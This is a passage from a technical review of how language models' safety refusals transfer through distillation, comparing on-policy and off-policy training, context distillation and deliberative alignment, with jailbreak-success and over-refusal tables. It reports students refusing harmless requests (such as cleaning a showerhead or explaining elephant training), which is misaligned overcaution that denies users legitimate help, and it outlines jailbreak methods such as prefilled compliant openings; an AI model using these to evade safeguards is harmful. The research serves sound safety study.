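The constant $K$ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. Du and colleagues estimated it at about 3.47 from published results for a model with an adjustable refusal threshold. Such a model could answer 85% of harmless requests and refuse 85% of harmful ones. Raising the refusal rate for harmful requests to 99% would reduce the share of harmless requests it answers to about 25%. On a test with only harmful prompts, this change would look like a large improvement. Du and colleagues did not run a distillation experiment, but their formula helps interpret the distillation experiments that follow.

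### Training on o1-mini's answers

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make open models safer in languages other than English. They sent 28,190 risky prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and recorded its answers. They then used LoRA to train three chat models to reproduce those answers. LoRA leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, here about 0.5% of the total.

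The test was MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. Six of the languages were absent from the training data. GPT-4o judged each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (gibberish or irrelevant). The teacher's jailbreak success rate was 3.1%. The table gives the students' rates in percent.

| Student | Before | After, main run | After, average of all runs | After training on simple refusals only |
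|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 5.9 |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up across five runs each. Llama's did not, since three of its four runs ended slightly below the starting rate. (The 12.4% average is calculated from the four individual results and differs from the 12.73% printed in the paper.) In those three runs, however, the share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71%, because more answers were invalid.

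The damage also occurred without LoRA and in larger models. Training all of Gemma's weights gave a rate of 19.8%. Among larger students, the rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B.

Like the medical student in the previous section, Qwen3-8B may have looked safer before training partly because it couldn't answer properly, so some of its increase in unsafe answers may not reflect lost refusals. Roughly two thirds of the additional unsafe answers were in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Training made its Swahili and Javanese answers more coherent, and unsafe answers rose about as much as invalid ones fell.

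Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the students refused harmless requests.

### Three proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues suggest that three causes combined: answers that came too close to harmful content, amplified flaws in the teacher, and forgetting.

A "boundary" refusal is an answer that is technically safe but engages closely with a dangerous or sensitive subject. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, for example, o1-mini discussed motorways and unemployment before concluding that his crimes far outweighed any benefit. The distilled Gemma answered the same question with a list of ideas that had appealed to Germans, including antisemitism.

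Another language model sorted o1-mini's answers and put 33.1% in the boundary group and 57.2% in a group of simple, direct refusals. The remaining 9.7% fit neither. Zhang and colleagues then trained new students on the simple refusals alone. Llama and Qwen became safer than before any distillation, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half.

This is good evidence that something in the discarded answers did harm, but it doesn't show that the boundary refusals were responsible. The filter also removed the 9.7%, which includes any answers in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request, and it cut the training set by 43%, which left less opportunity for forgetting. Zhang and colleagues don't report a control that removes the same number of answers at random, to test the effect of quantity, or one that removes only the unsafe answers, to test the effect of the teacher's mistakes. Their sorting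 instructions also treated lists and bullet points as signs of a boundary refusal, so the filter selected answers partly by format.

The second proposed cause is amplification of the teacher's own 3.1% rate. Gemma's rate was about six times as high, so copying alone can't explain the result. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which students exaggerated a teacher's biases, but they did not vary the teacher to see whether that happened here.

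They consider forgetting the most important cause and support this with scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.6% for Llama, from 60.6% to 53.0% for Gemma and from 92.1% to 87.5% for Qwen. Training on safety answers evidently overwrote something the models had learned. But the students trained only on simple refusals lost about as much accuracy, and two of them became safer, so a drop in maths accuracy does not reliably show what happened to a model's refusals.

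The safer students were not refusing everything, since Qwen still solved 87.7% of the maths problems. But these problems don't test how the students would respond to a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

### Whether the students needed o1-mini's reasoning

o1-mini reasons before it answers, and OpenAI does not release that reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue that the students therefore received the text of each refusal without the reasoning that led to it, and did not learn what makes a request harmful. Unlike the position of a hidden pedestrian, however, those reasons follow from the prompt, so a capable enough student could work them out.

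The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from plain forgetting, because no student trained on the reasoning. The simple refusals are evidence against the strongest form of the explanation, because they also came without reasoning, yet two of the three students that learned from them improved.

Refusing to help someone send anthrax by post takes little thought, while discussing Hitler's policies safely takes careful judgement about what to include. A student that copies only finished discussions may still learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where to stop. But forgetting could produce the same result, since training on long, informative answers could weaken a habit of refusing, just as training on harmless data can. If the teacher's reasoning were visible, researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by training two copies of one student on identical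 prompts and answers, with the reasoning included for only one of them.

Training a student on more answers from the same teacher may do little to make its refusals match the teacher's. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained a small Qwen model on between 500 and 4,000 answers from a larger one. With more answers, the similarity in meaning between the two models' responses rose from 0.834 to 0.863, but their agreement on whether to refuse rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%. The increase in agreement amounts to about 15 of the 1,000 test prompts and could be due to chance. Only about 120 of the prompts concerned safety.

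Another option is to avoid the other model's wording. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs the student to refuse, then trains it on the refusals it writes. The paper reports that the student's reasoning ability stays intact, unlike the maths scores of the students that copied o1-mini.

### Why the student's own answers matter

Off-policy distillation, which Zhang and colleagues used, has a weakness that doesn't depend on the quality of the refusals. Suppose that a student starts to comply with a harmful request with probability $p$, for example by writing "Sure, here is". Having started that way, it goes on to give harmful content with probability $q$. Its rate of unsafe answers is $p \times q$. The two kinds of training affect these numbers differently:

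1. In off-policy training, the teacher's answers start with a refusal. The student learns to start the same way, so $p$ falls.
2. These answers almost never contain a compliant opening, so the student gets no direct training in what to write after one. Its $q$ may hardly change.
3. In on-policy training, the student sometimes writes the compliant opening itself. The teacher then scores each possible next token, and a safe teacher favours tokens that break off the answer. Both $p$ and $q$ fall.

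Suppose $p$ starts at 0.2 and $q$ at 0.9, and that both methods reduce $p$ to 0.01 but only on-policy training reduces $q$, to 0.2. The off-policy student then gives unsafe answers 0.9% of the time and the on-policy student 0.2%, so both look safe. If a jailbreak or later training pushes $p$ back up to 0.2, those rates rise to 18% and 4%.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from on-policy training. When asked for tools to scrape email addresses, a student 250 steps into training apologised and then described some popular ones anyway. A teacher that refuses cleanly would rarely write such an answer, so its recorded answers would offer little help with correcting one. By step 500, the student refused without naming any tools.

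The method works only if the teacher can recover from an unsafe start. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that a teacher's guidance collapses late in an answer if the student's earlier text is unsafe. In the example, such a teacher lowers $p$ but has little effect on $q$.

### On-policy and off-policy transfer compared

Shang and colleagues used a teacher that should be good at recovering. Its developers had built safety into pretraining by rewriting moderately unsafe web pages as safe text and turning the worst pages into refusal dialogues and educational articles. The student was a standard model of the same size and family. Every student also trained on the same ordinary instruction and safety data.

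The main test was whether the refusals survived further training on harmless data. Shang and colleagues trained each finished model on GSM8K's maths problems and measured the jailbreak success rate, averaged over four sets of harmful requests, before and after. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Jailbreaks before maths training | Jailbreaks after | General ability |
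|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| Student, off-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| Student, on-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| Student, on-policy, ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |

Before the maths training, the off-policy and on-policy students of the safety-pretrained teacher were about equally safe. Afterwards, the off-policy student was slightly less safe than one with no distillation, while the on-policy student kept much of its teacher's robustness without inheriting the teacher's low general ability.

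The last row shows that on-policy training is not enough by itself. Shang and colleagues describe ordinary safety training as shallow. A teacher whose refusals depend mostly on the first few words can offer little correction after a compliant opening. They also found that, where the original student had written harmful words, on-policy distillation from the safety-pretrained teacher made those words much less likely than off-policy distillation did, as expected from the argument about $q$.

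The off-policy student was trained with the forward KL and the on-policy student with the reverse KL, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of on-policy training. The direction of the KL could also matter. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that the reverse KL suits safety because the student needs to avoid unacceptable answers, not to reproduce every acceptable one. Training an on-policy student with the forward KL would separate the two effects.

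Shang and colleagues also do not report how often any of these models refused harmless requests. They tested the models' abilities with ordinary maths, knowledge and common-sense questions, which would not show whether a model had become too cautious about sensitive subjects.

The transfer was weaker across model families. After the maths training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student had a jailbreak success rate of 11.6%, compared with 18.7% for ordinary safety training. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%. Different families split text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to match stretches of text before comparing probabilities. When they paired tokens by position instead, the smaller student's rate rose to 23.6%, higher than with no distillation.

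The student also lost robustness when the later training contained harmful examples. With 10% harmful examples, its jailbreak success rate on a separate test was 51.0%, compared with 57.4% for a model given ordinary safety training. At 20%, the student did no better than the ordinarily trained model, while the safety-pretrained model's rate was still 23.2%.

### A teacher that refuses almost everything

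A student can also learn refusals from a teacher that refuses too often to be useful as a product. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made such teachers by adding the refusal direction, described in the previous section, to a chat model's internal activations at every token. These teachers refused nearly every request, including, in one case, a request to explain how to clean a showerhead.

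The student was the same chat model without the alteration. It wrote answers to 100 harmful prompts, and the loss compared its probabilities with the teacher's for only 50 tokens associated with refusing, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The table shows, in percent, each model's average jailbreak success rate over seven tests and the share of 805 harmless instructions it refused.

| Model | Jailbreaks: before | Jailbreaks: student | Harmless refused: before | Harmless refused: student | Harmless refused: teacher |
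|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 96.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 100 |

The students did not pick up the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests, probably because all 100 training prompts were harmful. The loss therefore did not include the teacher's responses to harmless requests such as the showerhead question.

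The restriction to 50 tokens may have helped too. Without it, the students scored lower on maths and coding, but Li and colleagues don't report how often those students refused harmless requests. The choice of tokens also mattered. When the researchers picked them using text from the unaltered Llama-3-8B, the list filled up with line breaks. The student learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and the success rate of jailbreaks against it on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

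The improvement was large for the Qwen models and small for the Llama models, which trained at a tenth of the learning rate. But both Qwen students also refused about twice as many harmless instructions as before, though that was only 11 to 14 more out of 805. Du and colleagues' formula gives a $K$ of about 7.3 for Qwen2.5-7B before training and 7.8 after. By that estimate, the student became slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but most of its safety gain came from a greater general tendency to refuse.

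The 805 instructions were also easy cases. Refusing too much is a bigger risk with legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) examines such requests. It trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion, and the model became better at refusing other kinds of harmful request but also refused more legitimate ones. Near the boundary of the forbidden topic, wrongful refusals reached 49% in versions trained without paired examples from both sides of the boundary, and fell to 3–8% in versions trained with them. Examples near the boundary are therefore not harmful in themselves. Those in the o1-mini data showed the student how to discuss a dangerous subject, while the paired examples showed the model which requests to answer and which to refuse.

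### How the training objective can cause too many refusals

Even on-policy training can produce a student that refuses far more than its teacher. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B using 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless ones. One version of the training made the student refuse nearly all requests of both kinds. The other versions raised its refusals of harmful requests and lowered its refusals of harmless ones, moving both rates towards the teacher's.

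The successful versions compared student and teacher one token at a time, which is the usual method. The version that failed compared the probabilities of whole answers. When choosing its next token $v$, a student trained on whole answers is in effect copying an altered teacher, with probabilities proportional to

$$\mu(v)\,e^{-D(v)}.$$

Here $\mu(v)$ is the real teacher's probability for token $v$, and $D(v)$ is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's continuations after it. The student therefore gives more probability to openings after which its continuations are already close to the teacher's.

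Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models differ little on them. If they differ by 0.05 per token, $D$ is 1 for a 20-token refusal and 20 for a 400-token helpful answer. If the real teacher refuses with probability 0.175, the altered teacher refuses almost every time, because $0.175\,e^{-1}$ is about 0.06 and $0.825\,e^{-20}$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

As the student learns to match the teacher's helpful answers, $D$ shrinks and the distortion fades. With unlimited training, a flexible enough student would match the real teacher under either objective, but training can end long before that. The failed student would have scored as the safest on a test with only harmful requests.

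The direction of the KL divergence also affects how quickly a student can learn to refuse. Suppose the student assigns a refusal opening a probability of 0.001 and the teacher assigns it 0.9, with a compliant opening as the only alternative. Under the forward KL, the training signal for the refusal opening is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.899. Under the reverse KL, the signal has the student's probability as a factor and is only about 0.009, roughly a hundredth as large.

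Strauss and colleagues confirmed this slowness on a coding task, where students trained with the reverse KL struggled to learn new programming commands that a forward-KL student learned quickly. They did not test a model that had never learned to refuse. If the result carries over to refusals, the reverse KL would suit a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests, while a raw pretrained model would learn faster from the forward KL or an equal mixture of the two.

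## Safety instructions that only the teacher reads

A simple way to get a safe teacher is to put safety instructions in its prompt. In context distillation, the student then learns to give the same answers as this teacher without having the instructions in its own prompt. How well this works seems to depend on whether the instructions are the same for every request or include information about the particular case.

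### The loss

Write $x$ for the user's request, $y$ for the answer and $c$ for the instructions. In the version used by *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the student writes an answer without $c$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

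where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. This is the reverse KL. The older, off-policy version uses answers written by the teacher and the forward KL.

Suppose the policy allows explanations of how locks work but forbids help with opening someone else's lock. When a user asks how to get through a neighbour's front door, the student refuses with probability 0.2 before training, while the teacher, which has the policy in its prompt, refuses with probability 0.9. If complying is the only alternative, the reverse KL is 1.36. It falls to about 0.01 once the student refuses with probability 0.85. When a user asks how a pin tumbler lock works, the teacher and student both explain, so the loss is already near zero and training changes little.

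### From example conversations to written policies

In 2021, Askell and colleagues prompted a model with 14 conversations, none of which showed the assistant declining a harmful request. The prompt still improved the model's results on tests of harmful behaviour, which they took as a sign of generalisation. A model distilled from the prompted one did about as well on many of their tests, but not all. They used distillation partly so that the model would not have to process a long prompt every time it answered.

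Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, uses explicit policies and adds written reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* sets out the steps:

1. Each training prompt has a label for its safety category, such as self-harm or privacy, and each category has a written policy.
2. A reasoning model receives the prompt and the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
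3. The developers discard the policy, and a reward model filters out poor examples.
4. The student trains on the remaining reasoning and answers, with only the prompt as input.
5. Reinforcement learning often follows.

*PolicyAlign* uses an on-policy version, in which a teacher with the policy in its prompt scores answers that the student writes.

### Fixed and case-specific instructions

If the teacher reads the same policy for every request, the policy contains no information about any particular request. The mutual information that determines the student's minimum loss is then zero, so a flexible enough student could match the teacher on every kind of request in its training data.

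The floor can return when the teacher's instructions label each request as harmful or safe. In *EOPSA*, the teacher receives a note with each training request. The note states either that the request is harmful and the teacher must refuse it, or that it is safe and the teacher must neither refuse nor add a disclaimer. For most requests, it is obvious which note the teacher received. It is not obvious for a question about the dangerous dose of a common painkiller, which could come from a worried parent or from someone planning to poison a relative.

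Suppose that 30% of such questions have the "harmful" note, and that nothing in their wording distinguishes them from the rest. The teacher refuses with probability 0.9999 after a "harmful" note and 0.05 after a "safe" one. With the forward KL, the student learns the ordinary average and refuses about 33% of the time. The reverse KL gives a different compromise:

$$\pi(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_z \mu(a \mid x, z)^{\,p(z \mid x)},$$

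where $z$ is the note and $p(z \mid x)$ is how often it accompanies such a question. The student now refuses about 67% of the time, because a teacher that is almost certain counts for more than its share of the examples. Neither student can refuse only the poisoners.

A note about the user's true intention raises the same problem whenever the request does not reveal that intention. The problem does not arise if the note only spells out what a careful reader could infer from the request and the student is able to infer it too.

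The distinction between fixed and case-specific instructions is an inference from the averaging result. The experiments that follow provide some evidence about it, although they were not designed to test it.

### A fixed prompt for spotting hate speech

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* has the cleanest test of fixed instructions. The task was to judge whether a short text was offensive or hateful and explain why. The teacher received the same prompt for every text, with instructions to consider facts, opinions, emotional tone and sarcasm, and to answer in a set format. Each student started as a copy of its teacher, which did not change during training. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 texts held out from training.

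| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Every student did better without the prompt than the original model did with it, as one would expect if fixed instructions leave no gap. Some of the extra accuracy may come from practice on thousands of similar texts. The reported figures also average the three checkpoints of each student that scored best on the test itself, which inflates the students' scores. With 500 texts, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so the differences between on-policy and off-policy students could be due to chance.

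On-policy training had a clearer advantage in preserving the student's existing abilities. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student learned the safety prompt from the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on medical questions held steady with on-policy training but ended up about 4 points lower with off-policy training.

This was a test of classification, though, and a model that recognises hate speech may still write it on request.

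### A constitution that made the teacher terse

Fixed instructions can also transfer too well. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a safety constitution, which is written principles on what counts as risky and how to respond. The teacher and student were both Qwen3-VL-4B, which accepts images and text. The student trained on its own answers with the reverse KL.

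In this pilot study, the student became safer but much less useful. For example, the original model discussed how circuses train elephants, including the punishments and the criticism of them. The trained student said it couldn't help, gave a short condemnation and offered to talk about elephant welfare instead.

Wen and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to the teacher. With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher wrote shorter, more cautious and less varied answers, and the reverse KL then pushed the student further in that direction. The student's answers shared very little vocabulary with the constitution, so it had not simply copied phrases from it. Adding the forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain preserved most of the helpfulness but removed nearly all the safety gain on one of the main tests.

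They also offer a geometric account, which treats safety and expressiveness as two directions in the model's internal space with correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is −0.5, each unit of movement away from unsafe content reduces expressiveness by half a unit. The derivation assumes this correlation, so it shows how the collapse could happen but doesn't establish that it did happen this way.

To repair this, they fine-tune the teacher before distillation, with the constitution in its prompt. The training data consists of the model's own normal answers to ordinary requests and safe answers from stronger models. The original model rewrites the safe answers in its own style, and they match its usual answers in length. The table compares the results in percent. The BeaverTails-V figures are win rates against the original model, so 50 means no change.

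| Model | BeaverTails-V: safety | BeaverTails-V: helpfulness | VLGuard: safety | VLGuard: compliance with safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 | 95.0 |
| Pilot student | 64.5 | 25.0 | 91.7 | 96.6 |
| Student of a fine-tuned teacher, no constitution | 62.1 | 62.7 | 74.3 | 94.0 |
| Student of the repaired teacher | 77.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 94.8 |

The pilot student complied with safe VLGuard requests as often as before, so its main fault was giving answers with little substance rather than refusing indiscriminately. The repair fixed this but removed about half of the safety gain on VLGuard.

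In the main experiments, Wen and colleagues matched the constitution to the type of harm and left it out for general requests, so its presence gave the teacher some information about the request. But the repaired student was trained under the same arrangement and did well. The collapse therefore seems to be due to a flaw in the teacher that the student copied, which extra information for the student would not have fixed.

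When the repaired teacher was fine-tuned for five rounds instead of two, its student's safety win rate fell from 77.8% to 55.7%. Leaving out the model's own answers kept safety about the same but lowered accuracy on a visual maths test from 72.7% to 64.6%.

### Teachers told that a request is harmful

For harmful requests, *ThinkSafe* gives the model an instruction that begins, "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model answers harmless requests without any instruction. A separate classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model then trains on the remaining answers with the instruction removed.

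The instruction is essential. As a control, the researchers sampled five answers per request without it and kept a request only if all five were safe. A request that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time, so the data mostly contained requests the model already handled safely. They scored each model by averaging its unsafe-answer rates on three tests and its refusal rate on harmless requests, so lower is better. For Qwen3-8B, the score was 19.6% before training, 21.3% with the control data and 4.5% with ThinkSafe.

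The researchers also trained models on the refusals with the reasoning removed. The results bear on whether o1-mini's students suffered from not receiving its reasoning. The score rose from 29.5% to 44.4% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 student and from 19.1% to 33.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one, but fell slightly for the smallest Qwen3 model, from 29.6% to 27.0%. Reasoning therefore seems to help some models a great deal. However, the harmless examples kept their reasoning, so these models also had to learn when to reason, which may have caused some of the increase.

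In ThinkSafe's own tests, refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, changed by at most 2 percentage points in any of the seven models. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got less reassuring results on a different test. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, they repeated ThinkSafe's off-policy training and compared it with an on-policy method of their own. Their teacher received an instruction encouraging refusal for harmful requests and another encouraging help for harmless ones. The table gives, as percentages, the average jailbreak success rate on three tests and the share of harmless requests refused on WildBenign, a set drawn from a collection of jailbreak prompts.

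| Model | Jailbreaks: before | Jailbreaks: off-policy | Jailbreaks: on-policy | Harmless refused: before | Harmless refused: off-policy | Harmless refused: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 0.2 | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 0.5 | 27.0 | 8.7 |
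| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 | 8.1 |

All ten students became much safer, but they also refused far more harmless requests than before. An imitation gap would produce this pattern. The teacher refuses because its input labels a request as harmful. The student has to predict this without the label, so it also refuses some harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

The evidence is only suggestive, because a student can also become too cautious from training on so many refusals. A larger model should be better at working out the label from the request, yet the on-policy Qwen3 students show no steady improvement with size. A direct test would be to give the teacher one policy that covers both kinds of request and keep everything else the same. If the student then refused fewer harmless requests, the labels were probably the cause of the excess caution.

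*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a similar drawback when the teacher receives a harmful request in its original form and the student receives a version disguised by an attack.

The strength of the instruction also matters. Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidate instructions turned an unsafe answer by the untrained model into a safe one. They then trained three models, each with three instructions that had success rates ranging from 9% to 78%. In every model, stronger instructions gave safer students. This may explain why ThinkSafe, which used its simple instruction throughout, found on-policy training little better than off-policy training on Qwen3-0.6B (28.9% compared with 29.7%). On-policy training also took 37.2 hours, while off-policy training took about 3.

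### Teachers told what the user intends

The most direct evidence on case-specific notes comes from models that take both pictures and text. A request may be dangerous only because of the picture, as when a user asks for encouragement to change their hair with "this tool" and the photograph shows a lit cigarette. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) provided a teacher with notes on the user's intent in such cases.

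They began with notes from an earlier data set. Some described motives that neither the picture nor the text supported, and others assumed harm when an innocent reading was just as plausible. When an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B model received the notes, the share of its answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and the share that was both fully safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%.

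Deng and colleagues then used several AI agents to write new notes. The agents described the picture and the text separately, then combined the descriptions, and a final check removed safety labels, instructions to refuse and guesses about motive. The notes also recorded what remained uncertain. With these notes, the same model opened with a refusal 12.1% of the time and gave safe and helpful answers 41.7% of the time. The safe and helpful rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, so they appear to rest on only 60 scored answers.

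The more important test was whether the effect persisted after distillation. Students trained on 1,447 examples without the notes in the input, plus 2,500 ordinary conversations to preserve their general ability. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both fully safe and helpful. MOSSBench tests whether a model is oversensitive to harmless requests, while the other two sets focus on risky requests.

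| Notes given to the teacher | SIUO and HoliSafe | MOSSBench | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 43.9 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| None | 46.1 | 30.0 | 26.1 |
| Existing notes | 41.7 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| New notes, shuffled between examples | 43.6 | 31.0 | 31.8 |
| New notes | 53.5 | 37.0 | 34.1 |

The existing notes cut the student's success on MOSSBench by more than half. Deng and colleagues warn that misreading intent is worse than random label noise because it can systematically teach the student the wrong boundary.

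The new notes contain only what the student could find in its own picture and text, so in principle it can learn to do without them. The shuffled notes also fit the averaging result. A note from another example is unrelated to the student's input, so the student can learn only the average effect of such notes, and it ended up close to the original model.

The harm from the existing notes is harder to interpret. The notes contained claims that the student could not infer from its input, but many of those claims were also wrong, and the teacher was already refusing too much before distillation. The teacher's flaws are therefore enough to explain the harm. To isolate the effect of the information gap between teacher and student, researchers would need notes that are true but that the student cannot infer, such as notes on the real purposes of people who ask identically worded questions.

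### What remains of the original model

Unsafe habits remain after deliberative alignment, even though missing information should matter little when the student can read the whole request and has practised the reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* examined combinations of seven teachers and six students and found that a stronger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student.

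Many failures were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, the students often gave mostly safe answers to prompts they had failed on a single attempt. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of answering a harmful prompt unsafely on each attempt. Over eight attempts, it has only about a 6% chance of giving more unsafe answers than safe ones, but a 94% chance of giving an attacker at least one unsafe answer.

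On unsafe answers, the student's token probabilities were also closer to those of the original model, before training, than they were on safe answers. The researchers used a related measure, the similarity between the two models' internal activations, to choose among the eight answers. Picking the answer with the least similar activations cut the jailbreak success rate by a relative 28% to 35% on three tests. After further reinforcement learning, this method still cut the rate by 22% to 48%. Picking the answer that the student was most certain of raised the rate by 46% to 87% before reinforcement learning.

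These are signs of incomplete learning. The student has acquired the safe behaviour but sometimes reverts to the old one. Choosing the least similar answer only partly fixes this, because it lowered scores by 8% on school-level maths and 11% on a general knowledge test, and it requires generating eight answers for each one delivered.

### New wordings and new kinds of request

A fixed policy avoids a gap between teacher and student only for the kinds of request in the training data. Suppose a policy has 20 rules and the training prompts cover 12 of them. A student that ignores the other eight has the same loss as one that follows all 20, just as it would if the training data were only maths problems. If the student follows a rule that the prompts don't cover, it must have inferred it from the other rules or learned it in earlier training.

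Students do cope with new wordings of familiar harms. In one attack, an automated system keeps rewriting a harmful request in response to the target's answers. Deliberative alignment cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, but only from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Fu and colleagues' on-policy students also resisted attacks that supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. These attacks never succeeded against the two larger Qwen3 students, although no training prompts imitated them.

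The evidence that students apply a policy to new kinds of harm is much weaker. Askell and colleagues' prompt improved behaviour it gave no examples of, but a pretrained model already has some idea of what a polite and honest assistant would refuse. ThinkSafe also relies on the model's existing knowledge of harm, and cautions that its method may not work on a model without earlier safety training. In both cases, the instructions may have brought out a general idea of harmlessness that the model already had, and their specific content may have mattered little.

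Testing with an arbitrary rule would distinguish the two. A developer could write a policy that allows advice on repairing every household appliance except microwave ovens, then remove all questions about microwaves from the training prompts. If the student still declined to explain how to repair a microwave but helped with toasters, it would have learned the policy itself. None of the results above comes from such a test, so for now they support only the narrower claim that students reproduce a policy's effects on requests like those they trained on.

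## Teachers that know the answer and students that stop expressing doubt

A teacher's prompt can also contain the worked solution to the problem the student is trying to solve, as in the self-distillation method of Zhao and colleagues. Students trained this way often write shorter reasoning with fewer words that express doubt, such as "wait" or "maybe". They also often give more wrong answers on hard mathematics problems.

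### Why the teacher doesn't need to check its work

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the student gets each one right 90% of the time. Nothing in its text shows which steps are wrong, but rereading a step corrects 80% of errors. A student that never rereads solves 35% of such problems, and one that rereads every step solves 82%.

The teacher can compare each step with the solution, so it needs to write "wait" and reread a step only when that step is wrong. The student can't identify the wrong steps, so it learns the teacher's average rate of rereading. It rereads one step in ten at random and solves 38% of the problems. The teacher skips checking the correct steps because its input already contains what the checks would reveal, which is also why the teacher in Tiger Door never presses the button.

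If the teacher writes the training answers itself, they contain few corrections to learn from, because a teacher that has the solution rarely makes a mistake. Having the solution also justifies the teacher's short, confident reasoning, but a student that writes the same way without the solution is guessing that each step is right.

A student that got every step right wouldn't need the checks either, so losing them should mainly matter on problems at the edge of its ability.

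### How the solution changes the teacher's reasoning

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this change in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 student. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the student solved in one to four of eight attempts, and varied what it could read before answering. They counted how often it used ten markers of doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check". The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

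| What the model could read | Correct answers | Length in tokens | Doubt markers per answer | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Also the final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Also an answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Also the full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

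When the model could see the full solution, it wrote 95% fewer doubt markers. Most of that drop came from writing less, but the markers were also about two thirds less frequent in the text it did write. Showing it only the write-up, which was about 640 tokens long, had little effect on either measure. The model seems to stop deliberating when it can follow someone else's deliberation, but this happens much less when it can read only the result.

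### Correct answers that made a model worse

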